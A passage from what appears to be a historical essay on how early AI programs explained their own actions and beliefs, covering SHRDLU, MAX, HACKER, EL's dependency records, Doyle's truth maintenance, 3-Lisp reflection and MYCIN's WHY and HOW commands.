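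The user then typed "why?" The program went up one level from E8 to E6 and printed TO GET RID OF IT. So the first answer in the famous chain came from a record that the program made after the action, in response to a question. This was not a rationalization, since the theorem drew a sensible conclusion from a true record of what the program had done with the pyramid. But the conclusion was still an inference, and it was less secure than the links between the other records.

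The inference can fail if the hand is already holding the object. Early in the same dialogue, the user told the program to pick up a big red block and then to put a taller, blue one in the box. The program had to set down the red block first. If the user had then asked whether the program picked up the red block while it was putting the blue one in the box, the correct answer would have been no, because it had picked up the red block earlier. But the theorem as printed in the thesis doesn't check what the hand was holding. It would find the event of getting rid of the red block, infer that the program had just picked it up, and apparently answer yes.

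Anyone patient enough can now test predictions like this one. According to *SHRDLU and MicroPlanner* (2024), a discussion among people restoring MIT's old operating system, the restored system includes SHRDLU's source code and a working copy of the program.

### Up, down and to the top

With three more "why" questions, the user moved up the rest of the tree. The program had got rid of the pyramid TO CLEAN OFF THE RED CUBE, and it had cleaned off the cube TO PUT IT ON A LARGE GREEN CUBE. It had done that to stack up the three blocks. When the user asked why it had stacked them, the program found the special symbol and printed BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO. Winograd commented that the program remembered what it had done but not how the user had worded the request.

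The steps up the tree depended partly on the word "that". Most of the user's questions had the form "why did you do that?", and the program took "that" to mean the action most recently mentioned by either party. This was usually the action in its own last answer, so each question started one level higher. In a phrase like "do it", the program took "it" to mean the action the user had most recently mentioned. If the user had followed TO GET RID OF IT with "why did you do it?", the program would presumably have taken "it" to mean the pick-up and given the same answer again.

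The user's next question, "how did you do it?", therefore referred to building the stack. The program looked for the records immediately below E1 and described them in order, as three acts of putting a block somewhere, each followed by letting go of it. The answer did not mention the green pyramid because the program had moved it as part of a goal further down the tree. To learn about the pyramid through "how" questions, the user would have had to ask how the program put the red cube in place, and then how it cleaned off the cube.

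| Question | What the program describes | What it prints when it can go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The goal one level up | BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO |
| How? | The recorded goals one level down | I CAN'T ANALYZE HOW |
| When? | The user's command at the top | JUST NOW, or BEFORE followed by the next command |

Other answers required more work. When the user asked how many objects it had touched while building the stack, the program printed FOUR OF THEM, which is correct for three blocks and a pyramid. The user also asked what the red cube had supported before the program started to clean it off. The program used its list of movements to work out the earlier scene and printed THE GREEN PYRAMID. When the user then claimed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box at that time, the program replied that there had been only four and listed them.

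SHRDLU drew these answers from a trace, but it could do much more with its trace than GPS could. It could select the records relevant to a question, combine them with the time of another event, and use its previous answer to interpret the next question.

### Turning a record into a sentence

After SHRDLU found a record of an event, it had to express the record in English. Winograd attached a small program to each type of event for this purpose. The one for PUTON combined the verb "put", a description of the first object, the word "on", and a description of the second object. It used PUTTING to answer "how" questions and TO PUT to answer "why" questions. SHRDLU described an object by its color and size, and if that was not specific enough, it added what the object supported or what was to its left.

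Winograd found that an answer could describe each object accurately and still be incomprehensible. Without pronouns, the program's account of building the stack would have included the phrases "putting a large red block on the table", "letting go of a large red block" and "putting a large green cube on a large red block". A reader could not tell whether this involved one red block or three. The program therefore used "it" and "that cube" when it mentioned the same object again.

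The software developer Patrick van Bergen has since rebuilt the dialogue with a program called NLI-GO. *Processing SHRDLU demo sentence "Why?" with NLI-GO* (van Bergen, 2022) reports that this one exchange took him four months. Finding the reason was the easy part, because NLI-GO stores each action with a link to the action that started it and can follow that link. Most of the trouble was with the language. The program had to expand "why?" into "why did you pick it up?" and keep "it" attached to the green pyramid, but an early version took "it" to mean SHRDLU. The program also answered TO GET RID OF THE GREEN PYRAMID when it should have used a pronoun.

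van Bergen described SHRDLU as storing its actions in the same way, each with a link to its parent. That is right for most of the chain, but the thesis shows that the original program had to infer this particular pick-up. The two programs print the same words, and no user could tell from TO GET RID OF IT which of them had recorded the action and which had reconstructed it.

### What the records left out

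Winograd had SHRDLU record larger goals, such as putting one block on another, but not detailed steps such as individual hand movements, possibly in part to save memory. The program occupied roughly 80,000 words of storage, and a dialogue as long as the sample took up about 12,000 of them. When a user asked how the program had done something at the lowest recorded level, it found no smaller steps on record and printed I CAN'T ANALYZE HOW. This answer was accurate, because the program had a procedure for the action but could not examine it.

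The records also didn't include the reasons for the program's choices. The program built its stack with the green cube that had nothing on it, and it used a cube although the user would have accepted a pyramid. The record for that step showed only that it was part of building the stack, which would have been equally true of any other green cube. The program could therefore explain what each action was for, but not why it had chosen that action over another that would have served the same purpose.

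It had similar trouble with questions about what was possible. When the user asked whether the table could pick up blocks, the program printed NO because its definition of "pick up" required an animate subject. When asked whether a block could support a pyramid, it found an example in the scene and printed YES. Neither method worked for whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, so it printed I DON'T KNOW. Its theorems for placing objects contained the answer, but Winograd wrote that it could not read them, "even though these ultimately define its capabilities".

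The user next told the program to stack up two pyramids. It tried, failed, and printed I CAN'T, a fixed phrase it used for any command it could not carry out. The failure demonstrated the answer to the question the program had just been unable to answer. If the user had asked that question again, the program would presumably still have printed I DON'T KNOW, because the scene still contained no example and the program could not use its own failure as evidence.

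SHRDLU was better at rejecting a question with a false premise. After naming the biggest block "superblock", the user asked why the program had dropped it. The program printed I CAN'T EXPLAIN A NON-EXISTENT EVENT. It had no record of dropping anything, and it could not have dropped a block, because the theorem for letting go fails unless something is supporting the object. Winograd wrote special checks for such questions. They mattered because a program that built plausible explanations from a question's wording could easily have given a reason for the drop.

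However, this check treats the lack of a record as proof that nothing happened. That is reliable only if the program records every action a user might ask about, or can infer the missing ones. Without TCTE-PICKUP, the program would have had no record of picking up the green pyramid, and the check would have led it to deny having done so.

One of the program's statements about itself was not based on any record. Winograd gave it a theorem that the robot likes everything. Users could state their own likes in English, and the program would use those statements to answer questions about what the user liked. The robot's likes came only from the theorem, and nothing suggests that they affected which blocks it chose, whereas the fear that Aldous printed made withdrawal more likely.

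### Plans that failed

The program's records of failure depend on how PLANNER handles a wrong choice. Winograd illustrated this with a search for a fallible Greek. The data base contains the facts that Turing and Socrates are human and that Socrates is Greek, and a theorem says that humans are fallible. PLANNER may try Turing first, show that he is fallible, and then fail to show that he is Greek. It goes back to the point where it chose Turing, tries Socrates instead, and succeeds. On the way back, it undoes whatever it did after the wrong choice, including any additions to the data base.

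SHRDLU used the same method to plan its movements. If a block placed on the table would be in the way of a later step, PLANNER removed that move from the plan and tried putting the block somewhere else. The hand on the screen carried out only the plan that worked.

An abandoned plan should leave no event record. If a theorem fails, it never reaches the MEMOREND instruction at its end, which would add the record. If a subgoal succeeds but PLANNER later abandons it, PLANNER removes its record from the data base along with the other facts added for that subgoal. This follows from how the language works, but no question in the sample dialogue tests it.

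It made sense to remove the records of abandoned moves, because the hand never made those moves and the program might otherwise have reported actions it had not performed. But without the records, SHRDLU could not report a large part of its reasoning, including which possibilities it had tried and why they had failed. The printed trace of GPS did include dead ends. SHRDLU's account of the stack could be accurate in every statement and still cover little of the planning, which made the planning look more direct than it may have been.

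### The explanation that Winograd did not build

The demonstration showed that a program could answer a series of questions about its own actions, using records made largely while it worked, and could keep track of the context from one question to the next. It could also say when it had no explanation to give. The evidence is a single dialogue, which Winograd arranged to display one feature after another. He later said that the dialogue did not depend on patterns included specially for it, but it does not show how often the program would have handled a stranger's questions. He also became a critic of the program.

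As with the heating controller, the restricted domain made the program's actions much easier to explain. Nothing moved unless SHRDLU moved it, so a list of its own movements was a complete history of the scene. Each action usually had one purpose, so naming a single higher goal was an adequate reason. A program that dealt with people or with several conflicting goals would have needed more detailed records.

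Winograd thought the program should be able to report more about itself, even in the blocks world. If a user asked "How do you build stacks?", he wanted it to examine its own programs and produce a description beginning "First I find a space, then I choose blocks". The description would have come from its code rather than from a trace. He considered PLANNER's structure of goals and subgoals ideal for this. The program was also written in LISP, a language in which one program can treat another as data.

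When a user told SHRDLU that they liked blocks that were not red but disliked anything that supported a pyramid, the program turned the sentence into two new PLANNER theorems. It had no general way to do the reverse and turn a PLANNER expression into English. Its small phrase-writing programs worked for specific events, such as putting the red cube on the green one. To describe its method for building any stack, it would have had to express alternatives, repeated steps and conditions. A later program called MAX gave users more access to this kind of information.

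Winograd also imagined a user improving the program by explaining its mistakes to it. If its theorem for picking up a block failed whenever something was on top, the user could tell it in English to clear the block first, and it would add that goal to the start of the theorem. He wrote that the program would need a model of its own behavior, as well as of the blocks, to do this.

He hoped that a more advanced version would find such corrections itself, by working out why a chain of reasoning had failed and changing its theorems accordingly. To do this, it would have needed to keep some record of its failed attempts, but PLANNER was designed to undo them.

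## Fuller records and access to the program's own code, 1973 to 1984

SHRDLU recorded only its larger actions, discarded its failed plans and could not read its own theorems. Over the next decade, researchers wrote programs that overcame one or another of these limits. *Memory Model for a Robot* (Perkins, 1974) describes one of them, MAX, a Stanford program tested in Winograd's blocks world. Perkins gave it all of Winograd's questions, so that readers could compare MAX with SHRDLU, and added 22 new ones.

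MAX could not read English. Perkins typed each question in a formal notation and later added the English versions to the published dialogue. To ask "can a pyramid support a pyramid?", for example, Perkins typed IS POSSIBLE BLOCK(KINDOF = PYRAMID) ONTOP BLOCK(KINDOF = PYRAMID)? This meant MAX did not have to work out what "it" and "that" referred to, which had taken up most of van Bergen's four months on a single "why?". The comparison with SHRDLU therefore covers only memory and reasoning.

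### MAX's memory and its imaginary world

MAX had two databases. One described the current state of the world, listing each object's properties, such as its color, its location and what it was standing on. The other, the Historic Database, was a numbered list of everything that had happened, which Perkins called the Grapevine Array. It held the user's commands and questions, MAX's answers, and every action with a reason for it.

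The first command in the dialogue was to pick up a big red block, which had a green cube on top of it. MAX made 19 entries while carrying this out. In English, they begin and end like this:

- 1: the user tells MAX to pick up a big red block
- 2: action, move the hand to the green cube
- 3: reason, to grasp the green cube
- 4: action, grasp the green cube
- 5: reason, to take it off the red block
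- …
- 17: action, lift the red block
- 18: reason, the user set this task
- 19: MAX tells the user that it has done it

SHRDLU kept no event records for the hand movements in such a sequence. MAX's list had more than 370 entries by the 47th of the dialogue's 67 exchanges.

MAX could also try things out in what Perkins called an imaginary world. Copying the whole database would have been slow, so MAX stored an imaginary value only where it differed from the real one, putting the imaginary value to the left of an asterisk and the real one to the right. When it imagined stacking three red blocks, the entry for the small red cube read, in effect, "on the big red block * on the table". Each procedure read the side for the world it was working in. To return to reality, MAX only had to deal with the entries that had an asterisk.

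When the user asked whether MAX could stack three red blocks, MAX first checked whether it had ever done so. It had not, so it built the stack in the imaginary world and printed YES I IMAGINE I COULD DO THAT. When the user then asked whether it could stack three blocks of any color, MAX found the earlier attempt in its list, labeled as a thought, and printed YES I ALREADY FIGURED THAT OUT. The second answer took 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.7 for the first.

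Perkins acknowledged that both sentences were canned. But each was tied to a point in the program where there was only one thing to convey, as was Swartout's error message for patients who were too young. MAX printed "I IMAGINE" only after it had worked through the action in its imaginary world.

MAX used the same method for questions about the past. To find out what the red cube had supported earlier in the conversation, it reversed the later movements one by one in the imaginary world and checked the result. It then deleted that world, so it had to repeat the process for each of the next two questions about the same moment. Perkins joked in a comment that MAX was "afraid that he would not know when to delete" it, but the program had no variable for fear, and the programmer had made the decision.

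### Three questions for SHRDLU and MAX

| Question | SHRDLU | MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Can a pyramid support a pyramid? | I DON'T KNOW | No, because a block with a pointed top does not support any object |
| Why did you take the pyramid off the red cube? | TO PUT IT ON A LARGE GREEN CUBE | To put the small red cube on the big green cube that is now on a big red block |
| How would you build a pile? | Could not describe its method | Twelve steps, with coordinates |

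SHRDLU and MAX both had procedures that would not put one pyramid on another. Neither program could read its own procedures, but MAX could run them safely in the imaginary world. When it tried to place a pyramid on a pyramid there, the procedure that looks for an empty spot failed. Perkins had required every procedure to record why it failed, so this one left a message about the pointed top in the Grapevine Array, and MAX turned that message into its answer.

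The programs gave almost the same reason for clearing off the cube, but their answers differed when the user then asked "why did you do that?" SHRDLU answered that it had put the cube in place to build the stack. MAX printed that it had done so to move its hand from one location to another, which makes no sense as a reason for putting a cube on a stack.

MAX gave this answer because the formal version of Perkins's question asked for the reason attached to the next action in the list, which was letting go of the green pyramid. MAX had let go of the pyramid so that it could move its hand to the cube. Its answer therefore fit the formal question but not the English version that Perkins later printed above it. The next three questions went through moving the hand, grasping the cube and moving the cube, and returned to putting the cube on the stack. MAX answered BECAUSE YOU ASK ME TO only when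 Perkins asked one more question.

SHRDLU's reasons linked each action to the larger goal it served, but most of MAX's reasons linked an action to the one that came next, so a user who kept asking "why?" had to go through every small movement. One answer was SO THE GRASP STATUS OF MY HAND WOULD EQUAL GRASPING BLOCK(B5). Perkins had written that a user would in principle never need to know B5, MAX's internal name for the small red cube.

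"How" questions produced even more detail. MAX built a steeple, as the user had defined the word, from two green cubes and a red pyramid. When the user asked how it had done this, MAX printed 25 lines, only two of which described putting one object on top of another. The rest covered clearing objects away, moving the hand, and taking hold and letting go, with three coordinates for the start and end of each movement. A person might have said, "I cleared one green cube, put the other on it and put the pyramid on top."

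MAX's list covered more than SHRDLU's event records, and each line was accurate. When the user asked how it had built the earlier stack, MAX mentioned moving the green pyramid, which SHRDLU had left out. But the list had no levels, so MAX could not give a shorter answer. It printed every action from the beginning of the command to the end.

MAX's account of the pile had the same form. When the user asked how it would build one from a red, a green and a blue block, MAX built the pile in the imaginary world, then listed the steps with WOULD in front of each verb, including I WOULD MOVE MY HAND FROM -522 -608 -310 TO -75 -105 -210. Winograd had wanted SHRDLU to describe its general method for building stacks. MAX could only describe building one pile from one arrangement of the blocks, and moving the red pyramid even an inch would have changed the coordinates.

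MAX's wording was more careful than SHRDLU's on one question. When asked why it had dropped "superblock", SHRDLU printed that it couldn't explain a non-existent event. MAX searched its list and printed I DON'T REMEMBER DOING THAT, which means only that the list had no such entry.

### HACKER and the purpose of each step

The failure messages in the Grapevine Array also helped Perkins debug MAX, because they usually showed where a problem had started. A year earlier at MIT, Gerald Sussman had been working on HACKER, which wrote programs for stacking blocks and debugged them itself when they went wrong (Sussman 1973, *Progress Report*).

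Computers normally skip the comments that programmers write to explain what their code is for, but HACKER read its comments and wrote new ones. It started with one short program for putting one block on another, built around a single instruction, PUTON. A comment labeled NEEDS listed what had to be true first: the block's top had to be clear, and there had to be space for the block at its destination.

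If a user asked HACKER to put A on B when C was on top of A, PUTON would fail and return an error message. HACKER would check the NEEDS comment, find that A's top was not clear, and write code to clear it. It would insert this code before PUTON with the comment SETUP, which marked it as preparation for PUTON. Another comment, CODE-FOR, named the goal that a piece of code was meant to achieve.

SHRDLU's event records gave the purpose of an action on one occasion, while HACKER's comments gave the purpose of a step in the program itself, which applied every time the program ran. The heating controller had no record of the reasons for its ten minutes per degree, because the installer had kept them in a notebook. HACKER kept such reasons in the program for the code it wrote itself, but not for the inner workings of PUTON, which Sussman had given it ready-made.

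It needed these purposes to find more complicated bugs. Consider a tower with A on B and B on C, starting with all three blocks on the table. HACKER's first program for this went through the goals in the order given:

1. It put A on B and marked this result as protected, so that later steps could not undo it.
2. It tried to put B on C, which required clearing the top of B.
3. To clear B, it had to move A, but this would have undone the protected result. PUTON stopped and reported a protection violation.

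HACKER would then look back through the unfinished steps and their purposes for another solution. Moving A elsewhere would not help, because any move would take it off B. Making more space on C would not help either, because B's top would still have to be clear. The protection existed only because the program had put A on B first, so HACKER would swap the two goals and put B on C before putting A on B.

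Sussman described this reasoning in the first person: "I had to put A somewhere to get it off B." He added the "I" himself, and he described no procedure that would have printed the sentence, though it reads like a self-report. In January 1973 he noted that he had not yet coded this part of the debugging knowledge. His August thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973), presented HACKER as a problem solver that improved with practice. HACKER kept its programs in an "Answer Library", indexed by the type of problem they solved, and wrote a new one only when none of them applied.

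HACKER was also meant to look for faults in programs that worked. In one of Sussman's examples, it had to put both A and B on C. It placed A in the middle of C, found that there was no room for B, and pushed A into a corner. This solved the problem. HACKER had also recorded each movement on a history list, along with the step responsible. The list showed that it had moved A twice with nothing in between, so it would edit the first step to put A in the corner.

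This kind of repair was limited by the remedies Sussman had thought of. Tate (1975) discussed a case in which C starts on top of A and the goal is again A on B on C. Neither stacking order works. If the program puts A on B first, it must take A off again to move B. If it puts B on C first, A is at the bottom of the pile. HACKER could get around this by achieving a goal again after another step had undone it.

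Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, had argued that any solver of new problems must know a great deal about its own procedures, but need not know this "at the level of overt statements". HACKER fits this description well. It had information about itself that SHRDLU lacked, and used it to change what it did next, but it was not designed to answer users' questions about that information.

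### Dependency records

The programs described so far recorded reasons for actions or for pieces of code. A user may also want to know why a program holds a particular belief. A dependency record links a belief to the rule and the other beliefs that support it. Richard Stallman and Sussman used these records in EL, a program that calculated voltages and currents in electronic circuits. They described EL in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*.

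EL analyzed circuits somewhat as an engineer would by hand. *Prospects for Expert Systems in CAD* (Stefik and de Kleer, 1983) illustrates this with a ladder-shaped circuit. EL labels the unknown voltage at one corner *e*, then works out the other values from it one at a time. As a smaller example with invented numbers, suppose a 10-volt battery feeds a row of two resistors, the first 3 ohms and the second 2 ohms. A 4-ohm resistor connects the point between them back to the battery, and another 2-ohm resistor connects the far end of the row back to the battery.

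EL needs two kinds of rule, Ohm's law and Kirchhoff's laws. Under Ohm's law, the voltage across a resistor equals the current times the resistance. Under Kirchhoff's laws, the current flowing into any point equals the current flowing out, and voltages along a path can be added together.

| | Fact | Value | Rule | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voltage at the far end | *e* | Name for an unknown | – |
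| 2 | Current through the end resistor | *e*/2 | Ohm | 1 |
| 3 | Current through the second resistor in the row | *e*/2 | Kirchhoff | 2 |
| 4 | Voltage at the middle point | 2*e* | Ohm, Kirchhoff | 1, 3 |
| 5 | Current through the 4-ohm resistor | *e*/2 | Ohm | 4 |
| 6 | Current through the first resistor in the row | *e* | Kirchhoff | 3, 5 |
| 7 | Voltage at the battery | 5*e* | Ohm, Kirchhoff | 4, 6 |
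| 8 | *e* | 2 volts | The battery supplies 10 | 7 |

The last two columns are the dependency records. If an engineer asks why the middle point is at 4 volts, the program can print facts 4 and 8 and the rules behind them, then go back further on request. *Heuristic Techniques in Computer Aided Circuit Analysis*, an earlier paper on EL by Sussman and Stallman, presented the ability to explain results as a benefit of working this way. A program that solved for all the unknowns in one large set of equations would get the same voltages but would have no such steps to report.

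EL used the same records to recover from wrong guesses. For example, a transistor obeys different equations depending on whether it is on or off, so EL sometimes had to guess its state before it could continue. If the guess led to a contradiction, EL traced the contradiction through the dependency records to the guesses that had contributed to it. Stallman and Sussman called this method dependency-directed backtracking. PLANNER, by contrast, undid its most recent choice, even if that choice had nothing to do with the problem.

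Jon Doyle, also at MIT, turned these records into a truth maintenance system, a general tool that other programs could use. In *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (1977), he presented it as progress toward a computer system that could "reason about its own reasoning faculties". The problem-solving program supplies beliefs and the justifications for them, and the truth maintenance system works out which beliefs currently have support.

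Suppose the heating controller used such a system and held three beliefs:

- A: The house is empty this week. (The householder typed this in.)
- B: Nobody needs the room warm at 7:00. (This follows from A, by the rule that an empty house does not need heating.)
- C: The boiler should stay off this morning. (This follows from B, by the rule that the boiler runs only when someone needs the heat.)

If the householder comes home early and withdraws A, the system checks every belief that depends on it. B has lost its only support, so the system stops treating it as a belief, and then does the same with C. The controller can now decide about the boiler again. If B had a second justification, that it is Sunday and everyone sleeps late on Sundays, the system would keep B and C. The answer to "why is the boiler off?" would then change from "the house is empty" to "everyone sleeps late on Sundays".

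Some of Doyle's justifications depended on the absence of a belief. As long as the controller had no belief that the boiler was broken, it might assume that the boiler worked. If someone reported a fault, the assumption would lose its justification. Doyle called such a system non-monotonic, because new information can remove conclusions as well as add them.

After a contradiction, Doyle's system could also record which assumptions had caused it, so that the program would not repeat the mistake. Unlike PLANNER, the system kept this record when it dropped the beliefs that had led to the contradiction.

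Dependency records have one advantage over a trace as a source of self-reports, which is that the program uses the same records to explain its beliefs and to maintain them. The heating controller did not use its trace to run the boiler, but a program with dependency records would drop its belief in B if someone deleted the link between A and B. Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, wrote that recorded reasons would help to explain the actions of "responsible" programs.

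However, the truth maintenance system accepts whatever justification the problem solver gives it. If the problem solver reached B by some other route and then supplied the rule about empty houses, the system would store that rule. The record would correctly show what B now depends on, but not how the problem solver first reached B.

Dependency records can also fail to show what a program believed in the past. If the householder withdraws A at 8:00 and asks at 8:25 why the boiler stayed off earlier, the controller no longer believes A, B or C. The links are still stored, but without times, so the program also needs a trace to establish that it believed all three at 6:10. Doyle's system would also have kept a belief that rested on a false premise, since it checked only for support. This may be why Doyle (1983) used the more modest name "reason maintenance" in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*.

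### A program that can inspect its own interpreter

Doyle's records covered what a program believed and why, but not the workings of the interpreter that ran it. An interpreter is a program that carries out another program's instructions. It keeps track of which instruction comes next, what each name stands for, and what to do with each result. In most languages, the program being run cannot access most of this.

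In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I* (1982), Brian Cantwell Smith set out to build a system that could reason "effectively and consequentially" about its own inferential processes. His language for this, 3-Lisp, is a version of LISP whose interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program. Another 3-Lisp interpreter runs that one, and so on, forming an infinite tower. A real computer can't run infinitely many interpreters, so it creates a higher level only when a program uses it.

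A program asks by calling a reflective procedure, which, as *3-lisp*, an introduction to the language with code, explains, runs one level above its caller. Suppose the heating controller were written in 3-Lisp and called such a procedure just before switching on at 6:10. The procedure would receive three things:

- the instruction that was about to run, as text it could examine
- the current meaning of each name, such as 14 for the room temperature and 19 for the coming target
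- a description of what the program would do after this instruction

It could print or change any of these. For example, if the next instruction would switch on the boiler, it could replace that instruction with one that waits ten minutes. The reasoning was "consequential" in the sense that a change made on the upper level altered what happened on the lower one.

SHRDLU could examine its actions after finishing them, while 3-Lisp let a program examine a step before taking it. As Minsky had noted, a machine cannot analyze a step while taking it, so 3-Lisp paused the lower level of the program while the level above examined it. Examining that upper level required yet another level, much as Minsky's creature needed a model of its self-model. In practice, few questions require many levels. In a paper that described 3-Lisp programs as knowing their own text and the context in which they ran, Daniel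 Friedman and a colleague noted that they had already modeled a useful kind of reflection without a tower of levels.

Richard Weyhrauch's FOL, a proof-checking program at Stanford, had approached the same problem through logic in the 1970s. A user could set up a theory about, say, numbers, and a second theory, called META, about the formulas and proofs in the first. FOL connected the names in META to the actual formulas stored in its memory. If META contained a proof that every formula of a certain shape was provable in the first theory, FOL could accept such a formula there without working through its proof, using a fact about its own reasoning as a shortcut. Unlike 3-Lisp, which inspected a computation that was still running, FOL inspected statements and proofs.

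Smith's work influenced programming languages more than it influenced programs that explained themselves. Malenfant (1995) dated the start of computational reflection to that work and found it perhaps surprising that an idea so closely linked to artificial intelligence had been applied to programming languages.

### From code to an answer

Access to its code or to a running interpreter gives a program the information it needs to report on itself, but someone still has to decide what to leave out. If the 3-Lisp controller printed everything it could inspect at 6:10, the householder would get an instruction, a list of every name in use and a description of the rest of the program. The output would show that the room was at 14 and the target was 19, but nothing would mark these facts as the reason. MAX's 25 lines about the steeple had the same fault on a smaller scale.

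HACKER's routine for clearing the top of a block makes the difficulty clearer, because Sussman had included purposes in the code. The finished routine has comments nested four deep. Read from the outside in, they explain that clearing X means having no object on X. To achieve this, the code goes through each object Z1 on X and makes it true that Z1 is not on X. It is enough for Z1 to be on something other than X, called Z2, so the code chooses a possible Z2 and puts Z1 there.

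All of this is correct, and it explains a general method, as Winograd had wanted SHRDLU to do. But most people would prefer "I move whatever is on top of the block to somewhere else." To print that sentence, HACKER would have needed a way to recognize that four layers of code amounted to one ordinary action, a word for that action, and information that its listener was not interested in Z2. The code contains none of this because it runs correctly without it.

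Minsky and Papert had noticed something similar in people, who describe their own mental processes poorly even when they speak eloquently about them. They thought people need suitable concepts to analyze their own thinking, and must develop or learn these much as scientists develop theories. For a program, the programmer could supply the concepts in advance by writing the code in units that its users already understood. The designers of the medical program MYCIN did this with its rules, whose use the program recorded.

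## How MYCIN explained its questions and conclusions, 1973 to 1979

MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised physicians on treating bacterial infections, at first mainly infections of the blood. It asked questions about a patient, worked out which organisms were probably responsible, and recommended drugs and doses. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) explained why physicians needed such a program in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*. A heart patient who develops an infection after surgery may be under the care of a physician who is not an expert in infections. A blood sample can show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but identifying the bacteria takes 24 to 48 hours or more, so the physician often has to choose drugs before knowing which bacteria are present. They also cited an estimate that doctors had given penicillin to a quarter of all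 Americans in one recent year, and that almost 90% of those prescriptions were unnecessary.

MYCIN's builders expected physicians to want reasons for this kind of advice, as Swartout later did with his digitalis program. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, the project's account of its early decisions, lists seven requirements for a program that physicians would accept. One was that it should explain its reasoning well enough for them to decide whether to follow its advice, since they would be morally and legally responsible for the treatment.

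At first this was only the builders' intuition. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of this side of the project, reports that a survey of 200 physicians confirmed it almost ten years later, when they rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a consulting program. The survey is evidence of what physicians wanted, but not that explanations would improve their decisions.

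### From RULE to WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe, its programmer, added a command called RULE that displayed the rule MYCIN was using at that moment. The rule appeared in LISP, which few physicians could read. At a weekly meeting, the group realized that showing the rule in English would partly justify the question MYCIN had just asked. By the time of the first journal article on MYCIN, in 1973, a physician could type RULE instead of answering a question and see the rule in English.

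That year, an article by G. A. Gorry persuaded the group to go further. Gorry's team at MIT had written a program that gave good advice on kidney failure using decision analysis, a formal method for choosing between actions. He thought the method suited only small, well-defined choices, and his team had begun a second program that used AI techniques. He wrote that such a program would have to explain its reasons if experts were to use and improve it directly. It should identify the steps and facts in a deduction so that an expert could correct them.

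The RULE command displayed one rule without showing why MYCIN needed it. Randall Davis replaced it with WHY, which a physician could type several times in a row to see more of the reasoning, and added HOW, which traced the reasoning in the opposite direction. These commands became part of TEIRESIAS, a program Davis wrote for his thesis to help medical experts inspect and correct MYCIN's rules.

### Rules that the program could run and translate

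Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, described a program with 200 rules in 1975, and by 1978 it had almost 500. This is RULE037, slightly simplified:

- IF the organism is gram-negative, is a rod, is facultative, and did not infect the patient in a hospital,
- THEN there is strong evidence (.8) that it belongs to the enterobacteriaceae.

"Gram-negative" is a result of a staining test, and "rod" refers to a bacterium's shape. Facultative bacteria can grow with or without oxygen. The Enterobacteriaceae are a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

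The .8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that gives the strength of the evidence. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* explains that 1 means something is certainly true and −1 that it is certainly false. MYCIN also attached certainty factors to facts about the patient. To apply a rule, it multiplied the certainty of the weakest condition by the rule's own factor. It ignored a rule if its weakest condition had a certainty of .2 or less.

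MYCIN chose its rules by backward chaining, which means starting with a goal and looking for the rules and facts needed to reach it. To identify an organism, it fetched every rule with a conclusion about identity. If one of these rules depended on the organism's family, and the family was unknown, MYCIN made finding the family a subgoal and fetched the rules for that. When no rule could supply a fact, it asked the physician. For some facts, such as laboratory results, it asked first and tried its rules only if the physician didn't know.

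Davis and colleagues compared this to the way PLANNER worked in SHRDLU. But PLANNER needed only one method to succeed, and it undid the ones that failed. MYCIN normally tried every relevant rule, because each could add evidence for or against a conclusion, and it kept a record of the rules that failed.

RULE037 is written in LISP, but it also had to be readable as English. Its first condition has the form (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG). MYCIN stored a template for the test SAME, specifying that the next three items are an object, one of its properties and a value. It also stored an English phrase for each property. MYCIN filled in the template to produce "the gram stain of the organism is gramneg".

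The programmers wrote these templates and phrases for the parts of rules, not for whole rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reports only 60 basic parts, so programmers did not have to write a new explanation for a new rule built from them. Shortliffe printed an earlier version of RULE037 that requires the organism to be aerobic and has no condition about hospitals. When someone changed the rule, its translation changed too, whereas the heating controller's programmer had to remember to update the stored sentence separately.

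### Climbing and descending the history tree

MYCIN recorded its work in a structure called the history tree. Each entry listed a goal, along with the questions MYCIN had asked and the rules it had tried to reach that goal. The tree also recorded whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. When a rule needed another fact, MYCIN placed the goal of finding that fact one level below the rule.

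Scott and colleagues printed a consultation in which MYCIN had reached its fifteenth question, whether the patient had caught the infection in a hospital. This part of the history tree led to the question:

- Goal: the identity of ORGANISM-1
  - RULE003 needs the organism's family
    - Goal: the family of ORGANISM-1
      - RULE037 needs to know where the patient caught the infection
        - Goal: whether the infection came from a hospital (no rules, so ask question 15)

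The physician typed WHY instead of answering. "Why" could have meant several things, so MYCIN restated it as a question about why the requested fact was important. It then went up one level in its chain of reasoning and printed an explanation that the fact would help determine the organism's family, along with RULE037. MYCIN split the rule's conditions into two groups. It had already established that the organism was gram-negative (numbered 1.1), a rod (1.2) and facultative (1.3). Only the condition about the hospital (1.4) was still open.

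The physician typed WHY again, which now meant "why does the family matter?" MYCIN went up another level, to the goal of identifying the organism, and printed RULE003. This rule compares the organism with the members of its family and gives strong evidence (.9) for any that match.

The translation of RULE003 was much harder to read. One condition required the organism and at least one member of the family to agree on "the following properties: air conformation". "Air" is MYCIN's internal name for whether an organism needs oxygen. Davis and colleagues had admitted that their few rules for going through a list of items produced murky explanations, and RULE003 seems to be one of those rules.

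Next the physician typed HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN had determined that the organism was facultative. This led down a different branch to RULE027, which had given evidence of .8 that the organism was facultative and .2 that it was anaerobic, meaning that it grows without oxygen. HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, produced the answer YOU SAID SO and a reference to question 11.

HOW 1.3 also revealed that "facultative" had a certainty of only .8, although MYCIN's answer to WHY had listed it as established, just like the gram stain. If the physician now answered that the infection did not come from a hospital, and was certain of all the other answers, RULE037 would give the family a certainty of .8 × .8, or .64, not the .8 shown in the rule. The rule also didn't explain why hospitals mattered, and Clancey later made omissions of this kind a major criticism of MYCIN.

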